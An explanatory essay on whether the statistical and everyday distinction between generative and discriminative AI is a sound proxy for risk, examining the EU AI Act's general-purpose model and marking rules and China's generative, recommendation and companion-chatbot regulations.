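# Is the line between generative and discriminative AI a sound basis for regulating risk?

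## What generative and discriminative models are, and how a law uses a proxy

In machine learning, a program learns patterns from data instead of following rules that a person wrote. Statisticians classify the resulting models as generative or discriminative by what they learn about the data. The word "generative" has since taken on a wider meaning in ordinary speech and in law, where generative AI is AI that produces content such as text, images, audio or video. A number of governments now write separate rules for it because they believe it brings different or greater risks than AI that classifies, ranks or predicts. Whether that is a sound basis for regulation depends a good deal on evidence about risk. It also depends on which systems count as generative, and the statistical and everyday meanings cover different systems.

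### What each kind of model learns

A discriminative model learns p(y|x), the probability of a label y, such as "spam", given an input x, such as an email. A generative model learns the joint probability p(x,y), which is how often each input and label occur together. *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) makes the distinction this way, and statisticians still do. When the data have no labels, a generative model learns only p(x), which is how common each input is.

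Tsvetkov (2022), in slides for an undergraduate course, illustrated the difference with pictures of cats and dogs. The generative approach is to build one model of what cat pictures contain (whiskers, ears, eyes) and another for dog pictures, then check which model fits a new picture better. The discriminative approach is to learn only what separates the two groups. If the dogs in the training pictures wear collars and the cats do not, the model can tell them apart by the collar alone.

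A generative model can still classify. It does not hold p(y|x) directly, but Bayes' rule, the standard formula for turning a conditional probability around, supplies it:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) × p(y) / p(x)

Here p(y) is how common the label is, p(x|y) is how common the input is among items with that label, and p(x) is how common the input is overall. All three can be calculated from p(x,y), so p(y|x) can be too, but p(x,y) can't be recovered from p(y|x) alone. For example, the probability that an email is spam, given its words, doesn't determine how often those words occur, so it isn't enough to produce realistic new emails.

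### One spam filter, built both ways

Suppose 40 of 100 emails are spam. The word "free" appears in 24 of the spam emails and in 6 of the other 60.

A generative filter learns how often each label occurs and how often the word "free" occurs under each label. Spam makes up 0.4 of the mail, and "free" appears in 24/40 = 0.6 of the spam and 6/60 = 0.1 of the rest. For a new email containing "free", Bayes' rule gives a spam probability of (0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.24/0.30 = 0.8. This matches the original emails, where 24 of the 30 containing "free" were spam.

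A discriminative filter fits the 0.8 directly, without estimating word frequencies. The usual method is logistic regression, which adds up weighted evidence into a number z and converts it into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). On these 100 emails, the best fit starts z at −1.216 and adds 2.603 if the email contains "free". An email containing "free" therefore has z = 1.387, which the formula converts to 0.8.

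*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a standard textbook, puts the cut-off for a yes-or-no decision at 0.5. With that cut-off, both filters block the email. Both let through an email without "free", since only 16 of the 70 emails without the word were spam. Either filter would also have blocked all 6 legitimate emails among the 30 that contained "free". Because the filters make the same decisions, including the same mistakes, a user could not tell which one was running.

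Unlike the discriminative filter, the generative filter can also run in reverse to make up an email. It chooses "spam" with probability 0.4, then includes the word "free" with probability 0.6. The resulting email has at most one word, which is too little to count as content, but a model that learned the probabilities of whole sequences of words could write a plausible email the same way.

The two filters must agree when they use a single word, but real filters use thousands, and no one has enough email to count every combination. The simplest generative classifier, naive Bayes, avoids having to count combinations by treating the words as independent of each other once the label is known and multiplying their frequencies. That assumption fails if "winner" appears in exactly the same emails as "free". "Winner" then adds no information, but naive Bayes counts the same evidence twice, which raises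 the spam probability from 0.8 to 0.96. Logistic regression can split the weight between the two words and stay at 0.8.

Ng and Jordan compared these two methods. They proved that with unlimited data, logistic regression does at least as well as naive Bayes, but that naive Bayes can get close to its own, higher error rate with far fewer examples. The number of examples it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of features, rather than with the number of features itself. Their results on 15 datasets mostly matched this prediction, with naive Bayes ahead when data were scarce and logistic regression catching up or overtaking it as the data grew.

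Later work supports the finding but narrows it. Terner, Petersen and Wang (2025), in *Discriminative classification with generative features*, repeated the experiment on seven datasets, six of them from the original paper, and got curves of the same general shape. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, made a similar comparison using transformers, the neural-network design behind current language models. They found the early generative advantage in larger models but not in the smallest ones.

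Both the generative and the discriminative models in these experiments assign labels, and none of them writes text. The choice of method still has some bearing on risk. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) trained 180 text classifiers, including "fully generative" ones that compare how likely the text is under each possible label. Moving to a less precise number format, a routine way to save computing power, changed about one percent of the labels from a fully generative classifier and none from a discriminative one. They also cite work in which modeling the inputs made it easier to infer whether a particular person's record was in the training data. A regulator who oversees classifiers might reasonably ask about either point. But these points concern reliability and privacy within one kind of product, while most rules on generative AI respond to worries about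 fake images or persuasive text.

### Three lines that share one word

Those worries concern a system's output, which is separate from what its model learned. Dobriban (2025), in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, defines generative models as learned probability distributions that can be sampled, and notes that this formally includes ordinary classification, where the possible outputs are just the labels. Dobriban says people use "generative AI" to mean the case where the outputs are large objects that mean something to a human, such as a passage of text or a picture. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) draws the same boundary by complexity, with a generative system returning a structured object with many parts and a classifier returning a single value or label.

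AI systems can also be divided by how many tasks they can do. A task-specific system does one defined job, such as scoring loan applications, while a general-purpose model can do a wide range of them. There are therefore three lines: a statistical line (what the model learns), an output line (whether it produces content, or a score or label) and a generality line (whether it can do many tasks or one).

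Writers often merge different ways of distinguishing generative AI from other AI. The *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) divide machine learning by "type of task" into discriminative AI, which identifies what a thing is, and generative AI, which makes such things. They then explain generative AI by the distribution it learns, so their definition combines a distinction based on output with a statistical one. *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a paper on information systems, contrasts generative AI with "narrow AI" that has a specific task and a bounded range of outputs, so it combines output with generality.

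Official documents also use these terms differently from statisticians. In Singapore, the AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) describes generative AI as models that can generate text, images or other media and that learn the structure of their training data. It contrasts these with "traditional AI", also called "discriminative AI", which makes predictions from historical data. The naive Bayes spam filter makes predictions from historical data, so it is "discriminative" by this definition, although statisticians consider it the textbook example of a generative model.

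Four familiar systems show why the mix-up is easy to make. The entries for the credit score and the video feed apply to a common, simple design.

| System | What the model learns | What it outputs | Range of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | How text is distributed (generative) | Content: text | Many |
| Image generator | How images are distributed, given a description (generative) | Content: images | One kind of task, on any subject |
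| Credit score | The chance of default, given an application (discriminative) | A score | One |
| Video feed | The chance that a user watches a given video (discriminative) | A ranking of existing videos | One |

The chatbot uses a language model, which learns the probability of each next word given the words so far. *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (Tewari, 2025) explains that multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of the whole text, p(x). Choosing the next word is also a kind of classification, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, so even here the statistical line between generative and discriminative models is less clear than it looks. Many image generators are diffusion models. During training, the developer adds noise to real pictures in small steps, and a network learns to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure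 noise and removes it step by step.

A lender who builds a credit score with logistic regression has a discriminative model. Switching to naive Bayes would make the model generative in the statistical sense, but the applicant would still get a score. A video feed is a recommender, a system that selects and ranks items for a user. It fills a screen with videos that other people made, and its own output is the order in which they appear.

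For these four systems, the lines nearly coincide. The chatbot is generative, produces content and does many tasks, while the credit score has none of these traits. Someone who thinks mainly of chatbots and credit scores therefore has little reason to distinguish between the lines. Other systems are classified differently depending on which line is used. The naive Bayes filter is generative by what it learns, but it outputs a label and does one job. SEEDS, a weather model that *From Hallucination to Reliability* discusses, generates whole grids of meteorological data, so its output is complex but its purpose is narrow. Conversely, Jurafsky and Martin describe asking a large language model to label a piece of text, so that a general-purpose generative model outputs one word from a fixed list.

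A model also doesn't need a usable formula for p(x) to produce content. Tewari treats drawing new samples and estimating probabilities as separate tasks. A generative adversarial network, an older type of image generator, can produce pictures but can't calculate how probable any given picture is.

### Rules that work by proxy

A restaurant puts up a "No dogs allowed" sign. The owner wants to keep out animals that annoy the customers, but since nobody at the door can tell how an animal will behave, the rule relies on something anyone can see, which is whether the animal is a dog. Being a dog is a proxy, a feature that a rule uses to pick out cases because the thing that matters is hard to observe.

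The example comes from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, who explains in *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991) that such a rule goes wrong in two ways. It is over-inclusive because it covers harmless cases, such as a well-behaved guide dog, which it keeps out. It is also under-inclusive because it misses harmful ones, such as bears and pigs, which it lets in. Most rules have both faults, and broad categories tend to have them worse than narrow ones.

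The restaurant could instead tell the waiter to turn away annoying animals, but then the waiter's mistakes and prejudices would replace the sign's errors. In *Playing by the Rules*, Schauer treats this as a trade-off. Giving officials less discretion reduces their mistakes but creates more cases where the rule fits badly, and giving them more does the reverse. A rule in Schauer's sense is "entrenched", which means that officials follow its words even where the words fail its purpose. A rule that covers too much is also easier to correct than one that covers too little. A waiter who makes an exception for a guide dog seems to assume less power than one who reads "dogs" to include pigs, and Schauer suggests that the same is usually true of judges and police officers. If so, the harmful cases that a law leaves out deserve particular attention when legislators write it, since a court may hesitate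 to add them later.

Legislators who write rules for AI are in the restaurant owner's position. They want to prevent some harm but can't tell in advance how much of it a system will do, so they base the rule on a feature that an official can check. A law on "generative models" in the statistician's sense would cover the naive Bayes spam filter but not the logistic regression one. This would be a poor way to prevent deceptive text, because the naive Bayes filter deceives nobody, and a poor way to prevent the loss of legitimate mail, because both filters lose the same 6 emails. Defining generative models by their output avoids this problem because the law would then cover neither filter.

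Leaving both out makes sense if the harm comes from content, but it is a mistake if the harm comes from wrong decisions about people's mail, loans or jobs. One harmless text generator or one harmful classifier would not show that a law on generative AI uses a bad proxy. That depends on how often the feature and the harm occur together, how serious the missed cases are, and whether officials could check a better feature about as easily. Any rival definition has to meet the same standard.

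Because the three lines overlap, a legislator may choose "generates content" as the test without being especially concerned about content, since the best-known systems that generate it are also the ones that can do many different tasks. The law then uses output as a proxy for generality, and generality as a proxy for risk. This can fail if output is a poor guide to generality, or if generality is a poor guide to risk.

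## How the European Union uses generation as a sign of general purpose

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, has separate rules for models and systems. A model is the trained program, such as a language model, and a system is a product that uses it, such as a chatbot. Officials treat a model's ability to generate content as a sign that it can do many tasks. For systems that generate content, the Act adds duties such as marking the output as artificial. The Act's rules on high-risk systems depend on what a system is for, whether or not it generates content.

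### What counts as a general-purpose model

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many other products. The definition excludes models that developers use only for research or prototyping before release. It mentions self-supervision, in which a model learns from unlabeled data by predicting missing parts of it, but only as a common way to train such models. The definition does not require the model to generate content.

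The link between generation and general purpose appears in the recitals, the opening passages that explain a law. Recital 99 describes large generative models as "a typical example" of general-purpose models, because they can flexibly produce text, audio, images or video and so serve many different tasks. Under Recital 98, which relies on size instead, a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision. The word "typical" in Recital 99 allows for generative models that do only one job and general-purpose models that generate nothing.

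A model's provider, usually the company that developed it, must document the model for officials and for companies that build products on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) justify the documentation duties on the grounds that a wide range of products may depend on one model, and the copyright duties on the grounds that its training data may include protected works. Both reasons apply whether or not the model's output harms anyone who sees it.

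### The Commission's test

A company can't easily tell from the definition whether its model is general-purpose. The Commission considers it infeasible to list every capability that would count, and it wants conditions that are simple to check. Under its guidelines, it will therefore generally regard a model as general-purpose if the model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

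Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces one of the Commission's worked examples, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Its training took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, or about six operations per parameter per token. At that rate, training a model with one billion parameters would reach 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens.

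The 3.8-billion-parameter model has almost four times the parameters that recital 98 mentions, but it falls below the compute threshold. Another example has only one billion parameters but exceeds the threshold, having used 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. A model can therefore have more parameters than another and still use less compute.

The threshold has also risen tenfold, to 10^23 FLOP. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final versions, gives the draft figure as 10^22 FLOP. The European Commission explains that several of its reference models had used less than 10^23 FLOP, but that academic groups and non-profits had trained those models only for research, so they did not represent what the Act should cover. The increase reflects a view about which developers the law should cover, more than a finding about how much training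 makes a model general. The Commission describes compute as an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and it may use benchmark tests in the future.

The Commission justifies its choice of outputs mainly by arguing that a model that generates language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. This is reasonable, since text can be a legal summary, a recipe or a computer program. The argument for images and video is weaker. The Commission concedes that models producing them usually have a narrower range of uses, but includes them because it thinks the many different pictures they can produce can serve many distinct tasks. The guidelines give no method for counting tasks, so it is unclear whether drawing a cat and drawing a bridge are one task or two.

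### What decides the Commission's examples

The test is only indicative. In exceptional cases, a model passes but isn't general-purpose because it can't do a wide range of tasks, or fails but is general-purpose because it can. The Commission illustrates this with models that all used 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold, so they vary only in their output and range of tasks. The narrow models in the table are competent only at the job listed.

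| Model | Passes the test, according to the Commission | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with broad training data | Yes | Likely |
| Speech transcription | Yes | No |
| Image upscaling (raising the resolution) | Yes | No |
| Music from text prompts and lyrics | Yes | No |
| Chess or video games | No | No |
| Weather patterns | No | No |

If generation decided these cases, the law would cover the first four models. It probably covers only the first, because generality decides every case. The transcription model writes text, and the music model produces speech in the form of sung lyrics, but each does only one job. The chess and weather models fail the generation test, and they are also narrow, which supports the same result.

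The Commission gives three more examples of narrow models, each trained with 10^24 FLOP, that read text aloud, fill in damaged parts of images, or make sound effects. All three pass the test but fall outside the definition. Of the eight narrow models, six pass the test, but none meets the definition. These counts can't be used as an error rate because the Commission picked the cases to explain the exceptions. Among all the models that pass, broad language models may be far more common than large single-purpose ones.

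The Commission also uses "generate" loosely in its examples. The written test is whether a model can turn text into images. An upscaler turns one image into another, but the Commission treats it as passing because it produces images. A weather model doesn't pass even if, like SEEDS, it generates whole grids of data. The test depends on whether a model produces certain familiar kinds of content, so it differs from the statistical meaning of "generative" and is narrower than the everyday one.

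Whether a model generates content still affects what its developer has to show. The developer of a large transcription model has to explain why the model is narrow, while the developer of a large chess model can point out that it does not meet the test. In Schauer's terms, the Commission has not entrenched its rule, because officials can make exceptions. These exceptions correct for over-inclusion but require case-by-case assessment. The AI governance commentator Luiza Jarovsky, quoted by PPC Land, thought the passages that exclude narrow models were probably the most important in the guidelines.

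Under-inclusion is harder to correct. Suppose a developer trained a model to read any document and return scores or labels for hundreds of different purposes, but not to generate text. The model could meet the legal definition of general purpose and still fail the test. The guidelines allow for such a model in principle, but they give no example of one, and officials would have to identify it without generation as a sign.

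These paragraphs appear to be unchanged. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update, dates the guidelines 28 April 2026 but reports the same threshold of 10^23 FLOP. The download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the date as 18 July 2025 and mentions no revision. The Commission approved the content of a draft in July 2025, so the later date probably marks its formal adoption.

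### The higher tier for systemic risk

The Act adds duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most advanced of these models. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission, a provider must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach that level. The provider can argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

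The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Providers in this tier must evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The risks include what the Commission describes as loss of control over the model.

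The 10^25 FLOP presumption doesn't mention generation, but it applies only to general-purpose models, so a chess or weather model would stay outside the systemic-risk tier even at 10^26 FLOP. The Commission can designate a general-purpose model that falls below the compute threshold, but it can't designate a model whose range of tasks is too narrow to be general-purpose.

### Duties that follow from the output

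The Act's rules on models use generation as a clue to generality, but Article 50, which covers systems, regulates generation directly. Providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text, whether general-purpose or not, must mark the output in a machine-readable form so that software can detect that it is artificial. The music model from the Commission's examples is too narrow to count as general-purpose, but a company that sells a music generator based on it still has to mark the songs.

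This is a better use of the output line, because the worry is that people will mistake artificial content for the real thing, and a system that produces no content can't cause that mistake by itself. The rule still covers too much, since much generated content deceives nobody. Mayer Brown reports that the Commission's final guidelines on Article 50, adopted on 20 July 2026, recognize exceptions. One is technical material that only a few professionals inside a company will see. Another is content that people consume as the system produces it, if marking is not technically feasible and the audience knows it comes from AI.

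Deployers, the people or organizations that use a system, have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Deepfakes are realistic images, audio or video that would falsely appear authentic. Under the guidelines, a deepfake can show an invented person or event that could plausibly exist, but content may not count as a deepfake if the audience doesn't expect it to be authentic. The duty to disclose therefore targets the harm more directly than the duty to mark, but it also requires more judgment from officials.

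Article 50 covers more than generation. Chatbots and other interactive systems must disclose that they are AI, and the guidelines add that an agent must disclose whom it is acting for. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) gives the example of a shop whose cameras read customers' facial expressions to target advertisements. The shop must put up a notice. Its cameras classify emotions and produce no content, but customers still have an interest in knowing about them.

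The new bans are much narrower than the marking rule. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, prohibits certain systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. It also prohibits certain systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Earlier that year, users of the chatbot Grok had generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

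A company may not sell a system intended to make such material. It also may not sell a system that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards if users could foreseeably and repeatedly obtain the material from it without significant technical changes. The ban applies to users only if they set out to make the material. The European Union's list of possible safeguards includes cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. Some of these safeguards are classifiers, so whether a generator is lawful may depend on how well a classifier works.

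An ordinary image generator with good safeguards remains legal, as does one that only brightens an existing intimate photograph. The law names the harmful material instead of using generation as a proxy for it. This precision requires the discretion that Schauer describes, because officials must decide which safeguards are adequate for each system. Jarovsky (2026) reports in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, compared with €15 million or 3 percent for failing to mark content.

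### High-risk rules go by use

The Act's strictest general rules for lawful systems apply to high-risk AI, which it classifies by purpose. *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a system can fall into this category. It can be a safety component of a product that needs an outside assessment under EU laws listed in Annex I, such as the laws on lifts and toys, or it can have a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring or insurance pricing. Providers of high-risk systems must, among other things, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible.

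A credit-scoring system is high-risk whether the lender uses naive Bayes or logistic regression. Two systems in the same lift can also be classified differently because they have different purposes. Draft guidelines that the Commission published on 19 May 2026 treat a system that shuts the lift down when its cable is badly worn as a safety component, but not one that only chooses the most efficient order of stops.

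Mayer Brown describes an example from the draft guidelines in which a system that writes a job description could be exempt if a person chooses the qualifications, but is high-risk if the system decides which ones the job requires. The text might look similar in both cases, but the system influences who can get the job only in the second. A system that ranks applicants can also be high-risk, even if it generates no text.

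A general-purpose chatbot can also count as high-risk. If a provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't exclude high-risk uses, the draft guidelines treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. Simon and colleagues add that a contract term forbidding such uses is not enough if other materials, such as advertisements, suggest that the provider intends them. The same chatbot could therefore be subject to the rules for general-purpose models, the marking duty and the high-risk rules, each for a different reason.

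A system's use is also a proxy for risk, since not every system that helps with hiring endangers anyone's job prospects. The Act makes an exception for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they don't materially influence a decision. Similarly, the Commission makes an exception for narrow models that meet the compute-and-generation test. Both rules start with a feature that is fairly easy to check, then allow exceptions based on a closer look at the system.

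The 2026 amendments separate generative AI from other machine learning in one part of the high-risk regime. Some systems need an assessment by an outside body, and a new Annex XIV has codes for the kinds of technology that each body is competent to assess. Machine learning that is neither generative nor general-purpose has several codes, sorted by the kind of data involved. Generative systems and those based on general-purpose models share a single code, while agentic AI comes under "emerging" technologies. The codes serve only to match systems with assessors, who may well need different skills to test a chatbot than to test a credit score. They don't determine which systems are high-risk.

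### Which duties apply now, and which wait

The amendments also changed the timetable. It now runs as follows, with "release" standing for the Act's "placing on the market".

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The Act's original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models released from this date |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties by the Commission; Article 50, including marking for newly released generative systems |
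| 2 December 2026 | Marking for generative systems released before 2 August 2026; the two new bans |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for safety components and products under Annex I |

The EU can already enforce its rules on general-purpose models. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their market access, and fine providers up to €15 million or 3 percent of global turnover. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

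The amendments delayed high-risk duties for Annex III uses by 16 months from the original date of 2 August 2026. The European Union says it did this because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late, as were the national authorities and the arrangements for assessing systems. It also argues that keeping the old date would have raised costs too much. Part of this explanation has independent support. A European Parliament briefing found that by March 2026 only eight member states had reported setting up a single contact point for market surveillance, although the deadline had been August 2025.

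None of these reasons implies that a system that scores people is safer than one that writes text. The original timetable already put the duties for new general-purpose models a year ahead of those for Annex III uses, and the amendments widened the gap to 28 months. The Commission supervises general-purpose models itself, so it could start without waiting for every member state. The delay also doesn't depend on whether a system is generative. The high-risk duties are delayed equally for a chatbot and a logistic regression that both rank job applicants. The Act's first bans, including one on rating people through social scoring, took effect before any of its duties on generated content.

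The dates still partly reflect legislators' priorities. Legislators judged that the savings from a delay justified 16 more months without the high-risk duties, but they described the need to ban nudification tools as urgent. The Brussels Times reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce the ban, which took effect anyway. Weak national enforcement had helped to delay the high-risk duties, but it did not delay the ban. The comparison is imperfect, because a company can obey a ban on a specific kind of image without waiting for a detailed technical standard.

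How the rules treat older systems may matter more than the order of the deadlines. Providers of generative systems already on the market got four extra months to start marking output, and providers of older general-purpose models have until August 2027 to comply. Most high-risk systems released before their own deadline never have to comply unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must do so by 2 August 2030. Data protection law still applies to them. A hiring tool first sold to private employers in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk duties unless its design changes significantly, while the provider of a music generator released in 2024 already has to mark its songs.

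## How China regulates services that generate content

China's rules for generative AI services, in force since 15 August 2023, cover any public service that produces content, whether it does one job or hundreds. They therefore apply to a music generator offered to the public, which is too narrow to count as a general-purpose model in the EU. But generating content is only one of several functions that bring a service under Chinese regulation. China had already regulated recommenders in 2022, and it has since written separate rules for labelling AI-generated content and for companion chatbots.

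### What the 2023 Measures cover

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) with six other government bodies. Article 2 covers the use of generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Article 22 defines the technology, in the unofficial translation available from AGORA, as "models and relevant technologies that have the ability to generate content". The definition depends on output alone, with no threshold for training compute and no minimum range of tasks.

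An ordinary spam filter is outside these rules, but one built on a large language model is harder to classify. The model fits Article 22's definition because it can generate content, but the service probably falls outside Article 2 because it gives the public only a label.

The Measures exempt companies, universities and other organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A company that offers its model to the public through a programming interface instead of an app still counts as a provider. Where the state has other rules on using generative AI for news, film or art, those rules apply. The Measures also cover services from abroad, and if one breaks the rules, the regulator tells other agencies to take technical measures against it.

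### What providers must do

Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of values, and Article 4 prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is violent, obscene, or both false and harmful. Some of these rules protect individuals and others protect the state. Article 9 makes providers responsible as producers of online content, so a provider can't treat its chatbot's answers as someone else's speech. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model through further training, and report it to the authorities.

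The training-data rules address other harms, including those to authors, to people whose details are in the data, and to users who might get a false or biased answer. Providers must use data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. They must also take steps to make the data more accurate, objective and diverse, and to prevent discrimination when they choose data and design algorithms. If people label the data, the provider must train them and check samples of their work.

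Providers must label generated images and video so that people don't mistake them for real ones. They must also keep users' inputs confidential and take measures against overreliance or addiction among minors.

The last major duty applies only to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", meaning those that might influence what people think or help them organize. Their providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. The April 2023 draft had required every provider to apply for an assessment before offering a generative service to the public (Library of Congress, 2023). The final Measures don't define the quoted phrase, but a tool that draws machine parts seems much less likely to qualify than a chatbot that discusses the news.

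This second test makes the rules less over-inclusive. A service that generates content for the public must meet the basic duties, and whether the regulator examines it more closely depends on its potential influence on the public.

### A series of rules for different functions

The law firm survey *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) lists the 2023 Measures as the third in a series of regulations.

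| Rules | In force from | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Services that use algorithms to push, rank, filter or generate information for users |
| Deep synthesis | January 2023 | Services that generate text, speech, music, images or virtual people |
| Generative services | August 2023 | Services that generate content for the public |
| Labeling | September 2025 | Services that generate content, and platforms that distribute it |
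| Ethics review | March 2026 | AI research, development and other activities that may pose ethical risks |
| Human-like interaction | July 2026 | Services that simulate a person for continuing emotional interaction |

The recommendation rules address several harms that don't require any new content. A shopping site may not use a customer's habits to charge unreasonably different prices, and users must be able to turn off personalized recommendations. Services must also have a mode for minors that limits content and time. The rules list five types of algorithm, including generation and synthesis, so in 2022 China put generating content in the same legal category as ranking it.

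The deep synthesis rules and the 2023 Measures cover much the same outputs but mainly address different problems. The deep synthesis rules are about authenticity, so a service that swaps faces or imitates voices must display a notice that the result is artificial, and a tool that edits someone's face or voice must ask for separate consent. These rules also bind companies that supply the technology to other services. The 2023 Measures add duties on training data.

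The 2025 labeling rules require generated content to carry a visible or audible label and a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. Platforms that review apps before listing them must check whether an app generates content and whether its labels are complete. These requirements close a gap in rules that apply only to generators, because a fake video does most of its harm after it leaves the tool that made it.

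### Rules for companion chatbots

The newest rules in the series are narrower. City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the final text, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), identifies them as Order No. 21, which five government bodies issued on 10 April 2026 and which has been in force since 15 July. They cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. The rules exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools that don't provide such interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

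The draft was broader, applying to services that simulate human traits "and/or" engage in emotional interaction, according to Mayer Brown's *China Issues Draft Rules on Interactive AI Services* (2026). The draft also required a human operator to take over if a user expressed an intention to self-harm, whereas the final rules require the provider to intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes the final version as softer in several respects but stronger on protecting children.

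Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member. They must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and they may not prolong a conversation to stop someone from leaving. These rules address concerns about dependence. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 60 percent had used AI and more than 20 percent said they wanted to chat only with AI. The survey can't establish that chatbots caused this preference, because lonely children may be more likely to use them.

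Continuing emotional interaction is a better proxy for dependence than content generation, but it is harder to check. People rarely become attached to generative tools such as image upscalers. Most users of a general chatbot may use it for work while some treat it as a friend, and the list of exclusions doesn't specify how much emotional interaction brings a chatbot under the rules.

The fines are small. Where no other law sets a penalty, the maximum is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), and it applies only if a violation endangers someone's life or health and causes harm. Authorities can also order a provider to stop the service if it refuses to fix a violation or the case is serious. Stopping the service could cost a popular companion app much more than a fine.

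### One kind of risk, or risk in general?

China's recommendation, deep synthesis and generative AI rules all impose their strictest duties, a security assessment and filing, on services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people. Because this test doesn't depend on whether a service generates content, it suggests that China doesn't regard generation as a sign of risk in general. A news feed that generates nothing can meet the test, while a service that generates designs for machine parts probably can't. The 2023 Measures even have generative providers follow the filing procedure in the recommendation rules.

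Officials and outside experts describe the concern in similar terms. In China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), State Security Minister Chen Yixin warns that hostile forces use generative AI and automated accounts to spread political rumors cheaply and at scale, and calls this a direct threat to China's "political, institutional and ideological security". In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) refer to the Party's "unwavering focus" on information content. In *China's new AI rules*, the lawyer Sarah Zhao writes that the earlier rules focused on content safety, algorithm governance and data protection.

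The training-data duties fit this account less well. They protect copyright and privacy, which have little to do with public opinion. The 2023 Measures impose them only on generative services, although recommenders also learn from personal data. General laws, such as the Personal Information Protection Law, partly fill that gap. Generative services therefore have some duties unrelated to politics, but the regulations as a whole still treat generation mainly as one way to influence the public.

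The series also leaves out some systems that score people. A bank's credit-scoring model neither generates content nor recommends information to the public, so it is probably outside all of these rules except perhaps those on ethics review. The EU treats the same model as high-risk. A regulator worried mainly about public opinion has little reason to start with credit scores, even though a bad score can prevent an applicant from getting a loan.

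### Four products from one company

Suppose a Chinese company offers the public a feed that ranks other people's videos, an image tool, and a companion chatbot. It also has a language model that only its own engineers use, to write code. The rules would probably apply as follows.

| Rules | Video feed | Image tool | Companion chatbot | Internal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Yes | Yes, mainly for filing | Yes, mainly for filing | No |
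| Deep synthesis | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Generative services | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Labeling | If it carries generated videos | Yes | Yes | No |
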